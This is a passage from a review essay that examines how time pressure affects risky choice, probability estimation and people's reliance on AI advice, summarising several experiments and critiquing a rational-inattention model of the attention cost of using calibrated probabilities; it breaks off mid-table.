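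The second experiment also provides evidence of noise without relying on the model. In some pairs, one gamble was better whatever a person's attitude to risk, because it offered at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more. When the riskier gamble was the worse one, people wrongly chose it in 3.3% of cases when they had plenty of time and 9.7% under time pressure. When the safer gamble was the worse one, they wrongly chose it in 16.8% and 22.5% of cases, respectively. If time pressure had only made people fonder of risk, they should have wrongly chosen the safer gamble less often.

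These results are good evidence that people choose less consistently under time pressure, but they don't establish why. The model assumes that each person uses one strategy throughout a condition, so someone who weighed everything on one choice and compared worst outcomes on the next would look like a noisy user of a single strategy. Some of the measured noise could come from people occasionally using heuristics.

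Random error also can't explain the results of every experiment on time pressure. In *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description* (Wegier and Spaniol, 2015), 40 students chose between a certain amount and a gamble. With possible gains, the share of risky choices rose from 34% to 40% under time pressure, although this could have been chance. With possible losses, it fell from 38% to 32%. More random error would normally have pushed that figure up towards 50%, so the students may have become more cautious about losses. In a second experiment, participants learned the odds by sampling outcomes instead of reading them, and time pressure had no detectable effect on their risk taking.

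The wider literature is just as divided about the direction of the effect. Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, reviewed four decades of research and found that 38.5% of the measured effects showed more risk-taking under time pressure and 61.5% showed less. They propose that the results depend partly on the kind of time limit and on how noticeable and severe the bad outcomes are. Noise in people's choices could add to the disagreement, because it raises the share of risky choices when most people prefer the safer option and lowers it when most prefer the riskier one.

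### Simple rules can be slow

The idea that people in a hurry fall back on heuristics assumes that heuristics are quick. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, tested that assumption for two well-known rules. Tallying means counting the cues (pieces of evidence) in favour of each option and choosing the option with more. The best-cue rule (take-the-best) means deciding by the most informative cue and moving to the next only if there is a tie. Tallying is compensatory, meaning that several weak cues can outweigh a strong one, but it is still a shortcut because it gives every cue equal weight.

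Participants judged which of two countries would have the higher GDP the following year, based on seven invented economic statistics. In one example, Country B was better on four statistics, and Country A was better only on the most important statistic on which they differed. Tallying would lead to B and the best-cue rule to A. The two rules disagreed in this way on every trial, so each answer showed whether the participant had applied the assigned rule. After 72 practice trials, participants judged the same pairs both at their own pace and with a 2-second limit.

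In the first experiment, with 206 people, coloured ticks and crosses showed which country was better on each statistic, and the order of the statistics changed from trial to trial. People could see at a glance which country had more ticks, and those who tallied applied their rule equally well with and without the time limit. Those using the best-cue rule had to search for the most important statistic. They were slower, and they followed their rule much less often under time pressure. Their answers suggested that many had time to use only the first cue.

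A second experiment, with 194 people, reversed the result. The statistics now appeared in order of importance, which made the best cue easy to find. Words such as "better" and "worse" replaced the ticks and crosses, which made counting harder. Time pressure disrupted tallying more than it disrupted the best-cue rule.

The speed of a heuristic therefore depends on how the information is laid out as well as on how much of it a person uses. Someone who decides by an AI's probability alone is using a kind of best-cue rule, which should be quick if the number is prominent and slow if they have to look for it. The experiments can't show which rule people would choose, because the experimenters told them which to use. But they show that people can fail to carry out a simple rule under time pressure, and that their choices may then look random.

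### Estimating probabilities against the clock

In *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate probabilities from what they knew about causes and effects. These estimates show what people think the probabilities are, which choices between gambles don't reveal. Participants first learned how three events were connected, for example that low interest rates and high trade deficits each tend to cause low retirement savings. They then had 6, 9 or 20 seconds to estimate the chance of one event, given information about the others.

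People make three well-known errors in this kind of task:

- **Using irrelevant information.** Suppose that rain makes a road wet and a wet road is slippery. Once someone knows the road is wet, learning that it rained shouldn't change their estimate that it is slippery, but people often let it.
- **Failing to explain away.** If a friend has a headache that only flu or alcohol could have caused, learning that the friend was drinking should make flu seem less likely. People often don't adjust enough.
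- **Conservatism.** People give answers that are too close to 50%, which is a form of compression.

In the first experiment, participants' estimates were off by an average of 14.5 percentage points when they had 6 seconds and 12.6 points when they had 20. The first two errors hardly changed. In one set of questions, participants knew that an effect had occurred and had to judge how likely it was that a particular cause was present. The correct answer was 71% if they knew nothing about the other possible cause and 100% if they knew it was absent. Across all three deadlines, learning that the other cause was absent raised their estimates by only about half a point instead of 29. The data were about 11 times more likely if the deadline made no difference to this error than if it did.

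This is a problem for an account in which people estimate probabilities by sampling, which means imagining possible cases one at a time and counting how often the event occurs. A simplified example shows how time would matter. Suppose the correct answer is 75% and half of the imagined cases are relevant to the question. Someone who imagines only two cases has a 25% chance of imagining no relevant one. If they then answer 50%, their average answer is 69%. With six cases, the average is almost 75%.

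The best-known version, Davis and Rehder's Mutation Sampler, also assumes that small samples are biased, which is how it explains the first two errors. Shorter deadlines should therefore have made those errors larger, but they didn't. The model also predicts that shorter deadlines lead to more answers of almost exactly 50%, but there was no such increase.

The results are also hard to reconcile with accounts that attribute the errors to heuristics. If heuristics cause the errors and people use them more when they are in a hurry, the errors should grow as the deadline gets shorter. Kolvoort and colleagues suggest that some heuristics may be so quick and natural that people use them even when they have plenty of time, in which case giving people longer would not help.

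Kolvoort and colleagues conclude that conservatism has a different source from the other two errors and that time pressure makes it worse. They suggest that people combine what they work out from the question with a prior expectation that answers near the middle are reasonable, and rely on that expectation when they are unsure. This explanation is similar to Enke and Graeber's account of compression.

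However, the evidence that deadlines increase conservatism is weak. In the first experiment, answers were about 6.4 points too close to 50% with the 6-second deadline and about 5 points with the longer ones, but statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether this difference was real. The second experiment showed no effect of the deadline. In both experiments, people tended to give more conservative answers when they took longer to respond. This may be because they were running out of time, or because they took longer over questions they found hard.

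### Who misses the deadline

An experiment on time pressure can give misleading results if people who miss the deadline drop out of the data. Kocher, Schindler and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters in *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects*. They gave 379 people two sets of 24 choices between gambles, one with ample time and one with tight limits. Under time pressure, participants had 120 seconds for the first twelve choices and 80 seconds for the other twelve, and could divide the time as they liked. An unanswered choice counted as the worst possible outcome.

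Under time pressure, 90 people failed to finish at least one group of twelve choices. With ample time, these people had made better choices than the others but had worked more slowly, averaging 324 seconds over the 24 choices compared with 221 for everyone else. Under pressure, they again did better on the early choices, but they spent too long on them and ran out of time.

The table shows the results when researchers leave these people out. The second row covers choices between a gamble with a possible gain and a gamble with only losses, where the gamble with only losses was better on average. Choosing the gamble with the eye-catching gain is therefore a rough sign that someone used a heuristic.

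| | Everyone, ample time | Everyone, time pressure | Only those who met the limits, ample time | Only those who met the limits, time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected payoff, counting unanswered choices | −€1.18 | −€1.47 | −€1.21 | −€1.22 |
| Share choosing the eye-catching gain | 57.4% | 57.8% | 60.7% | 60.8% |

Time pressure did almost no harm among people who met the limits. Across all participants, it lowered the expected payoff by 29 cents, mostly because unanswered choices were heavily penalized.

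Excluding people who miss a time limit can also create a false effect. Suppose a researcher gave one group ample time and another a tight limit, then discarded everyone who missed the limit. With these figures, the researcher would compare 57.4% for ample time with 60.8% for the tight limit and wrongly conclude that time pressure makes people choose eye-catching gains more often. The people who met the limits chose those gains just as often when they had ample time.

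Kocher and colleagues found a small shift towards avoiding eye-catching losses, from 53.6% to 54.8% of the relevant choices. This could be a heuristic effect, but the figures exclude unanswered choices, which came mostly at the end, so part of the shift might come from the change in which choices were counted.

Many earlier experiments may have similar problems. Kocher and colleagues list 15 studies of time pressure and risky choice. They see possible selection problems in six and found too little information to judge two others. Five of the remaining seven put people under only weak time pressure. Only one of the 15, from 1985, was clearly free of both selection problems and weak time pressure.

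Selection could also affect the other experiments described here, but it is less of a threat to them. Olschewski and Rieskamp compared the same people with and without time pressure, so differences between people can't explain their result. But if people mainly missed the deadline on difficult pairs, the remaining choices would be easier than average and the true increase in noise would be larger than the measured one. In the first experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and Love, the exclusion rules removed 26% of participants using the best-cue rule and 1% of those who tallied, but including everyone led to the same conclusions.

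Participants in Kolvoort and colleagues' first experiment missed the deadline on only 19 trials. But the researchers excluded 35 of the 78 people in the two experiments because their estimates were no more accurate than answering 50% every time. The reasoning errors may therefore be stable only among people who can do the task reasonably well.

People who cope badly with time pressure may avoid jobs like emergency medicine or trading. The choices students make under a deadline in a laboratory may therefore be a poor predictor of the choices made by professionals who work under time pressure every day.

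### How far haste leads to heuristics

Time pressure seems to lead some people to use simpler rules, but most participants in Olschewski and Rieskamp's experiments kept weighing payoffs against risk, only less reliably. Kolvoort and colleagues also found that people can make the same reasoning errors whether or not they are short of time. So when someone under a deadline uses a shortcut, researchers can't assume that the deadline caused it.

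People also ignore probabilities for reasons that have little to do with time. *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* (Philips, Pachur and colleagues, 2025) compared choices between medicines with unpleasant side effects and choices between equivalent losses of money. Earlier studies had found that when outcomes are upsetting, people often ignore probabilities and simply avoid the worst outcome. If they do so because strong feelings leave them less capacity to think, time pressure should increase the difference between the two kinds of choice, but it did not among the 153 students tested. The experimenters only told the students to answer as fast as possible, which may create less pressure than a strict deadline.

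Time pressure may also do little harm when people have a calibrated probability and know their action threshold, because they only need to compare the two, which is about as quick as using a heuristic. Combining the probability with private information takes more steps, so time pressure should do more harm there. None of these experiments tested this directly.

The four-case example suggests a way to tell whether a deadline makes choices noisier or leads people to use a cruder rule. Suppose a doctor uses the correct threshold of 0.2 but chooses with some noise, getting 16% of the 0.1 and 0.3 cases wrong, for an average loss of 0.44. If a deadline doubles the noise, the share of patients treated rises from 16% to 31% at 0.1 and falls from 84% to 69% at 0.3, and the average loss rises to 0.49. If the deadline instead makes the doctor treat only when the condition is more likely than not, almost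 no patients in either group will be treated, and the loss will be about 0.525. Both changes reduce treatment at 0.3, but at 0.1 the added noise increases treatment while the cruder rule reduces it, so an experiment needs cases on both sides of the threshold.

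## Time limits when the advice comes from an AI

A deadline could affect people's use of an AI's advice in three ways. They might ignore the advice, because they already have an answer and weighing the advice against it takes an extra step. They might follow it blindly, because copying is the quickest way to finish. Or they might use it inconsistently, accepting it in one case and rejecting it in the next for no good reason, as deadlines made people less consistent when choosing between gambles. Any of these can lower accuracy, so researchers need measures other than accuracy to tell them apart.

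### Measuring appropriate reliance

Advice can lead people to correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) therefore measure appropriate reliance with two rates from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. A person answers, sees the AI's advice, and answers again.

- The **correction rate** covers cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switches to the right answer.
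- The **resistance rate** covers cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person keeps the right answer.

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and someone with plenty of time has a correction rate of 60% and a resistance rate of 80%. The table shows what happens if haste changes their behaviour in 40% of cases.

| Effect of haste on those cases | Correction rate | Resistance rate |
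|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% |
| They ignore the AI | 36% | 88% |
| They copy the AI | 76% | 48% |
| They toss a coin when they and the AI disagree | 56% | 68% |

Ignoring and copying move the two rates in opposite directions, while tossing a coin pulls both towards 50%.

A low resistance rate can result from good decisions. If a calibrated AI gives an answer a 90% chance of being right and the person has only weak evidence against it, they should follow the AI, although they will be wrong one time in ten. Someone who correctly followed such an AI every time would have a correction rate of 100% and a resistance rate of zero. The two rates measure how a deadline changes people's behaviour better than they measure whether people use a probability well.

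### Logic puzzles against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked members of the public to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants saw its recommendation with a short explanation, but no probability.

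In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half saw a clock counting down the 20 minutes and another counting down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, which they could exceed without penalty. One group got no advice, one saw advice together with the puzzle, one saw it after giving a first answer, and a fourth got a random mixture. In the table, a second-best medicine counts as half correct, and "bad advice" means any recommendation other than the best one.

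| AI's advice | Accuracy, no clock → clock | Seconds per puzzle | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When the advice came with the puzzle, time limits made people follow bad advice much more often. This is the clearest evidence that haste leads people to copy an AI. Even then, they didn't follow 41% of the bad recommendations, and they scored 74%, compared with the 70% they would have scored by copying every recommendation.

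The extra reliance also did little harm to their accuracy. Bad advice came up in 40% of puzzles, so following it 18 percentage points more often affected only about 7% of them, and half of the bad recommendations still earned half credit. Under time limits, accuracy divided by time, a rough score per minute, was 1.08 for people who saw the advice with the puzzle, 0.83 for those who answered before seeing it and 0.70 for those without advice. Participants were told to treat as many patients as possible as well as to be accurate, so relying on the AI was arguably a sensible way to use limited time.

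An earlier experiment with 159 people found no significant increase in reliance on bad advice. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks, and people who had worked under the clocks kept working fast after the clocks disappeared. This makes it harder to test for time pressure by giving people more time, because they may keep the habit of working fast. Comparing separate groups, one of which has never faced the deadline, avoids this problem.

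People also differed in how much they relied on the AI. Those who followed more bad advice than most in the first ten minutes tended to do so again in the second ten. In an exploratory analysis of the group with mixed advice, these people scored 55% on hard puzzles under time limits when they saw the advice before answering, and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others did about equally well either way and were faster when they saw the advice first.

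### The first answer tends to stick

One explanation for the effect of order is anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust it as they think. If time runs out, they stop adjusting too early. Suppose an AI gives a probability of 80% and a person's own evidence suggests 40%. With plenty of time, the person moves halfway from the first number to the second and settles on 60%, whichever came first. In a hurry, they move only a quarter of the way, so they end up at 70% if they started from the AI's number but at 50% if they started from their own. Time pressure therefore makes them rely on the AI more in the first case and less in the second.

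*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments that fit this account. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start of a task, and people given more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed the AI's recommendation after people had given a first answer, and those given more time were more likely to accept it. The puzzle experiment fits less well, because people who answered before seeing the advice followed slightly more bad advice under time limits. But the limits also hurried their first answer, and a person who has barely started on a puzzle has little to anchor on.

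Mastrianni and colleagues tested decision support for doctors who treat badly injured children. They gave 35 trauma specialists, almost all of them doctors, 12 simulated cases based on real patients. A voice described each patient for about a minute and a half, and participants had until 30 seconds after it finished to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They worked without AI support, with a display that summarised the patient's information, or with the same display plus a risk prediction and a recommendation for each treatment. The experimenters deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong, and participants had no calibrated probability that a given recommendation was right.

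Participants made the right decision about 55% of the time without AI support and 64% to 68% of the time with the full display. It is unclear how much of this gain came from following the recommendations, because participants were not detectably more accurate when the recommendation was right than when it was wrong. In a third of the decisions, they had moved on to the next patient before the recommendation appeared.

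From the published counts, we can also roughly calculate the two rates for decisions that participants made before seeing the recommendation. When they had started wrong and the recommendation was right, they switched in 15 of 66 cases, a correction rate of 23%. When they had started right and the recommendation was wrong, they kept their answer in 29 of 31 cases, a resistance rate of 94%. This is what we would expect from people who mostly ignore late advice. But every case had a time limit, so the experiment can't show whether haste was the reason or whether specialists would trust their first answers just as much without a limit.

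### When people follow good and bad advice less well

Haduong and Smith compared a time limit with the threat of losing money. Their 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. One group saw only the verdict, another also saw highlighted words that had influenced it, and a third saw a written explanation from ChatGPT. No group saw a probability, and the experimenters didn't say how accurate the AI was.

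Each person judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes. The ordinary scheme paid 50 cents for a correct answer. A second scheme also took away 80 cents for a wrong one, and a third paid the 50 cents only if the correct answer came within 30 seconds.

The time limit lowered accuracy slightly, from about 55% to 52%. The exact numbers are doubtful because the published figures are identical for all three groups, which conflicts with the finding that people with written explanations were more accurate. Under the time limit, the correction rate and the resistance rate both fell significantly in the group with written explanations, and both also fell in the group with highlighted words. In the group that saw only the verdict, the resistance rate fell but the correction rate hardly changed.

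Haduong and Smith conclude that stressed participants relied more on the AI, and a few participants said they had. But if people had simply copied the AI more often, the correction rate should have risen. Instead, both rates fell, which looks more like erratic use, perhaps with some people copying the AI and others keeping their hurried guesses. The time limit also applied to the first answers, so it may have changed which cases counted towards each rate.

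The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. People under the time limit took about 20 seconds per review, although the limit allowed them the roughly 30 seconds that people took under the other schemes. So at least some of the harm came from rushing rather than from a shortage of time.

These results are weak evidence of how haste affects the use of good information, because the AI's advice was no better than guessing. The experimenters chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. People are barely better than chance at this task, so even without a time limit, participants had almost nothing to help them tell good advice from bad.

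People could do more to check the advice in an experiment reported in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). The experimenters gave 485 people reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, with either 30 seconds for each puzzle or no time limit. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the experimenters had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. The chatbot gave a short justification but no probability.

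| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Right advice followed, if they consulted it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Wrong advice followed, if they consulted it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Accuracy on one puzzle without it | 46.9% | 32.6% |

The time limit did not make people more likely to consult the chatbot or follow its advice. They seem to have followed correct advice less often, which would mean they became worse at telling it from wrong advice, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit affected the two kinds of advice differently. Asking a chatbot a question and reading its reply also takes much of the 30 seconds. Unanswered puzzles counted as wrong, so some people may have meant to follow the advice but run out of time.

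The time limits increased copying in the alien puzzles but not here, perhaps because copying a recommendation already on the screen saves time, whereas getting one from a chatbot takes time.

### Ten seconds per image

Only one of these experiments lets us measure how much weight people under a deadline give to an AI's number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. They judged every image first without help and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The AI estimated an amount, not a probability, but combining either with one's own judgement is a similar task.

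Without the countdown, the experts' own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.57 in their final estimates, and the AI's had a weight of 0.41. With the countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. A second measure of reliance, which runs from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its number), rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown. This fits the anchoring account, because the experts saw the AI's number before making a fresh judgement.

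Less consistent estimates could also produce this result. The reliance measure compares how far the second estimate is from the first with how far it is from the AI's. Suppose an expert who ignores the AI says 30% the first time, and the AI says 50%. If the second estimate differs from the first in a random direction, the measure averages 0.21 when the difference is 5 points and 0.38 when it is 10. The expert seems to rely more on the AI but is only less consistent. As in the radiology study, noise can also shift the estimated weights from a person's own judgement to the AI's. The experts' unaided estimates were less accurate under the countdown, with an average error of 15.3 points instead of 13.6, so they may well have been noisier.

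With the AI, the average error was lower, at 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. But some laboratory tests need at least 25% tumour cells, and in 38 of 560 judgements experts moved from the right side of that threshold to the wrong side, in line with a wrong AI estimate. They made the opposite change in 29. Estimates that are more accurate on average can still lead to worse decisions if the errors fall near a threshold. The 38 harmful changes split evenly between images with and without the countdown, so there was no sign that haste made them more common, though such small numbers could hide a moderate effect.

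The experts also seem not to have noticed that they were doing worse. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to analyse the same experiment, reports that their average confidence with the AI was 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

### The missing test with a calibrated probability

A direct test of the time-pressure explanation would give people a calibrated probability and vary how long they had to use it. None of these experiments did both. A search of arXiv preprints from 2025 and 2026 also found no experiment that randomly varied both the deadline and the display of a probability, though one may have appeared elsewhere. Some recent experiments include part of this design. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) used an AI whose stated confidence was close to calibrated, but studied its effect on people's confidence in themselves. *Explainability and AI Confidence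 in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) showed participants the AI's probabilities for breast images and recorded how long they took to decide.

The closest evidence comes from *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz, 2026), in which 780 employees in Türkiye answered 24 workplace problems, each with an AI recommendation that expressed high or low confidence. Six of the problems had a time limit. Participants accepted bad advice in 30.8% of cases with a time limit and 35.1% without one, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for other features of the problems and the participants. The time limit always applied to the same six problems, so we can't separate the effect of haste from the effect of those problems' content. The AI's confidence was also a cue written into each problem, not a calibrated probability.

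Results with bare recommendations may not carry over to probabilities. A recommendation can be copied at once, while a probability has to be compared with an action threshold, so time pressure might do more harm when people are given probabilities. But people can also use probabilities to decide where to spend their time. Suppose someone has ten cases and time to check only five. Checking gives the right answer 80% of the time, and they go by the result. The AI is 95% sure of its answer on five cases and 55% sure on the other five. If they see only its recommendations, they have to pick five cases at random to check, and they get 7.75 right on average. If they see the probabilities, they can check the five uncertain cases and get 8.75 right on average. The fact-checkers in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues had no deadline, but they behaved a little like this, spending less time on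 statements when the AI was confident.

A direct test would randomly assign people to a deadline or ample time, and to a calibrated probability or only a recommendation based on it. Each person would have some private information and see some cases twice, to show whether they use the advice consistently. If lack of time is why people use probabilities badly, those with ample time should do at least as well as the threshold rule. The radiologists had no explicit time limits and still did worse than the AI on many cases, so a deadline can't be the only cause.

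### Countdowns and busy workplaces

A countdown is a poor model of a busy hospital. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases, not because each case has a time limit. A doctor with a heavy workload can save time on an easy patient and spend it on a difficult one, which a fixed limit per case prevents. A calibrated probability should therefore be more useful under a heavy workload than under a countdown, as long as the doctor uses it to decide which patients need a closer look. The alien puzzles come closest to a heavy workload, because participants could divide their 20 minutes as they liked.

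In emergencies, information also arrives gradually. Mastrianni and colleagues note that an AI can analyse an X-ray before the doctor opens it, but it receives information about an injured patient at the same time as the medical team or later. A later recommendation is likely to be more accurate because it uses more information, but the team may have already decided by then.

Interruptions could do harm even when there is enough time overall. A doctor who returns to a case after a phone call may remember only that the AI's probability was "low", which is too coarse to combine with the patient's history. Mizrak and colleagues found no link between interruptions and accuracy, but only four of their 24 problems included an interruption.

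Hospital records could show whether doctors depart from an AI's probabilities more often, or less consistently, when more patients are waiting. The comparison would have to adjust for how sick the patients are, because a busy night in an emergency department may also bring in sicker people, and doctors have good reasons to disagree with the AI about them.

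## Is the cost of attention the common cause?

The effort of thinking about a number may explain why people round probabilities, use them erratically or have no time for them. The attention cost of information is the mental effort of using it, expressed in the same units as the gain from a better decision. If that cost is high enough, using a probability badly could be a reasonable way to save effort. Gans suggests this explanation and models it, but the model leaves out most of the behaviour that the explanation should cover.

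### The argument

Gans is mainly interested in how to train AI systems. Developers can train a system to give calibrated probabilities and let users apply their own action thresholds, or they can build the costs of false alarms and misses into the training. Under Gans's assumptions, the second method produces less informative predictions, so the first is at least as good for every decision, provided that users can apply a threshold without effort. The radiologists serve as evidence that they can't. The argument has four steps:

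1. Radiologists received probabilities from an AI and knew that these were well calibrated.
2. They didn't act on them as decision theory recommends. Many overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own.
3. Using a probability takes attention, time, working memory and some skill with statistics, all of which are scarce.
4. People therefore fall back on coarse heuristics, ignore the probabilities, or apply them inconsistently under time pressure.

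Gans calls this "a natural interpretation" of the radiologists' behaviour and doesn't claim that the experiment proved it. The experimenters recorded time and clicks, but they didn't measure how much effort attention took. The first two steps would look the same if the radiologists had misunderstood how the AI's evidence related to their own. The third step is surely right, but the effort may be too small to matter, especially when a doctor only has to compare a number with a known threshold.

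Gans cites the 2023 version of the radiology study. The revision that Agarwal and colleagues published in November 2025 supports only part of the description.

| Gans's description | The 2025 revision |
|---|---|
| Radiologists knew that the AI's numbers were well calibrated | The experimenters told them how the AI's accuracy compared with radiologists'. The account of this training doesn't mention calibration |
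| Many overrode confident predictions | Radiologists improved when they saw a confident prediction that an abnormality was absent, but still did worse than the AI alone. The harm came from uncertain predictions |
| The experimenters recommend giving many cases to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone | They do, because AI assistance brought no average improvement |
| The likely cause is the cost of processing probabilities | The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and counted shared evidence twice |

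The first difference matters most, because radiologists who had no assurance that the AI was calibrated may have had good reason to discount its probabilities. The fact-checking experiment would support the argument better, because its participants knew the AI was calibrated and still overrode it too often when its confidence was high.

### Measuring information in bits

The model belongs to a branch of economics called rational inattention, which began with work by Christopher Sims. People in these models choose how much to learn by weighing the benefit of a better decision against the cost of learning. The usual measure of learning is the reduction in a person's uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, that uncertainty is the entropy

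h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the probability of "yes". Entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, about 0.47 bits at 0.1 or 0.9, and zero when the answer is certain.

An AI's probability usually leaves a person less uncertain than the base rate did. The average reduction is the mutual information between the AI's probability and the outcome:

mutual information = h(base rate) − average of h(AI's probability).

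An AI that always returns the base rate has a mutual information of zero. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, an infallible AI has a mutual information of 1 bit.

In Gans's model, a user must either ignore the AI and act on the base rate, or learn the AI's probability and make the best decision. Learning the probability reduces the user's utility by a fixed amount for each bit of mutual information.

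Suppose that the base rate is 0.5 and that either kind of error causes a loss of 1. Someone with no AI is wrong half the time, for an average loss of 0.5. Tool A gives a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, so its user is wrong 10% of the time. Tool B gives 0.2 or 0.8, so its user is wrong 20% of the time. Tool A provides 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information, and tool B provides 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. The table adds the cost of attention to the loss from errors.

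| Price per bit | Total loss with tool A | Total loss with tool B | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.26 | Use A |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.37 | Use B |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.45 | Use B |
| 1.2 | 0.74 | 0.53 | Use neither and lose 0.50 |

Tool A prevents 0.1 more errors per case than tool B but takes 0.253 more bits to process, so it is the better tool as long as the cost of attention is below 0.1/0.253, or about 0.40 errors per bit. Compared with no tool at all, A prevents 0.4 errors for 0.531 bits, so people ignore it when the cost of attention is above about 0.75. B prevents 0.3 errors for 0.278 bits, so they ignore it only above about 1.08. At a cost of 0.9, people who have only A, the more accurate tool, ignore it and are wrong half the time, whereas people who have only B use it and are wrong 20% of the time.

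This result holds only if users can't simplify a tool themselves. Reversing tool A's answer at random one time in eight would turn it into tool B. If users could do that without any attention, and then needed attention only for the information that was left, A could never be worse than B. Gans acknowledges this and replies that people have to work with the interface they are given. For example, a radiologist can decide how much to rely on an AI but can't redesign its display.

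That is true of the display but less true of the radiologist's thinking. A radiologist who reads "0.87" as "probably" has simplified the signal without changing the display. The coarse heuristics in the fourth step of the argument are simplifications of this kind, and the model rules them out.

### Neither neglect nor perfect use

The radiologists moved towards the AI's probabilities but gave its evidence only about a quarter of the proper weight, which fits neither of the model's two options.

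Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the weights separately for each radiologist, and the estimates cluster around the overall figure instead of splitting into zeros and ones. This counts against one possible defence of the model, that the average weight is about a quarter because a quarter of radiologists use the AI fully, since attending to it takes them little effort, while the rest find it hard and ignore it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the statistical method pulls individual estimates towards the average, and because a radiologist might use the AI fully on some patients and ignore it on others.

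However, a mixture of ignoring the AI and using it perfectly can't explain the harm from uncertain predictions, because neither would have left radiologists worse off than before.

### People who know something already

In the model, someone who ignores the AI has only the base rate, whereas a radiologist would still have the X-ray and perhaps the patient's history. Gans notes that the comparison between the two training methods may not hold when users have other evidence, but doesn't add such evidence to the model of attention.

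Replacing the base rate with the person's own probability fills this gap. Suppose a doctor can consult tool A, whose evidence is independent of the doctor's own, and either error is still a loss of 1. A doctor whose own probability is 0.5 should consult the tool if the cost of attention is at most about 0.75 per bit. At 0.3, the limit falls to about 0.44. At 0.05, the doctor should ignore the tool however low the cost of attention, because even a "yes" would raise the probability only to 0.32, which is too low to change the decision.

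The extended model therefore predicts that people use an AI when they are unsure and ignore it when they are confident. That fits the finding that AI appeared to help radiologists who had been unsure, but not that it appeared to harm those who had been confident that an abnormality was absent.

### The price of a confident number

Mutual information is an odd measure of the effort it takes to use a probability that is already on the screen. With a base rate of 0.5, a prediction of 0.9 removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty and a prediction of 0.6 only 0.03, so the confident prediction contributes about 18 times as much to the measured effort. Yet most people would find the confident prediction easier to act on, and the fact-checkers spent less time on a statement when the AI was confident.

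Under this measure, an infallible AI in the example would save 0.5 errors per case and carry 1 bit, so people should ignore it once attending to a bit is worse than making 0.5 errors. If attending to a bit were as bad as making 0.6 errors, they would, oddly, ignore an AI that is never wrong but use one that is wrong 10% of the time.

One possible reply is that the user commits attention to the tool as a whole before seeing any particular number. This is correct, but it doesn't help with the infallible AI. Another is that a confident number may take more effort if it contradicts what the user believes. This is plausible, but the effort then depends on the user's own evidence, which the model leaves out.

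Mutual information makes more sense as a measure of the effort needed to find something out, for example by studying an X-ray. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) uses rational inattention in this way. It considers an AI that gives a short list of possible answers, and assumes that the list takes no effort to absorb and saves the user from considering every possibility. The same theory can therefore imply that an AI's output saves attention or that it requires attention, depending on what the modeller assumes.

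### Attention without a deadline

The radiologists worked without a deadline, which is evidence against the "under time pressure" part of Gans's interpretation more than against the idea of an attention cost. In the model, multitasking and a lack of statistical training can also raise the attention cost of each bit of information. Payment per case, which most of the radiologists received, could raise it too.

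But if the cost of attention can vary for so many reasons, researchers need to measure it independently of how well people decide. Otherwise they can count any bad decision as evidence of a high cost.

### Heuristics from limited capacity

In other models of this family, people can use part of the information, and one experiment shows how a heuristic could emerge from these models. In *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task*, Lindig-León, Kaur and Braun (2022) asked 16 people to sort panels of abstract symbols into two equally common classes. Each panel contained up to three clues, which were particular arrangements of four symbols hidden among distractors. Participants learned from feedback which clues went with which class, and had 1, 3 or 5 seconds to answer.

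| Clue | Share of class 1 panels with the clue | Share of class 2 panels with the clue |
|---|---|---|
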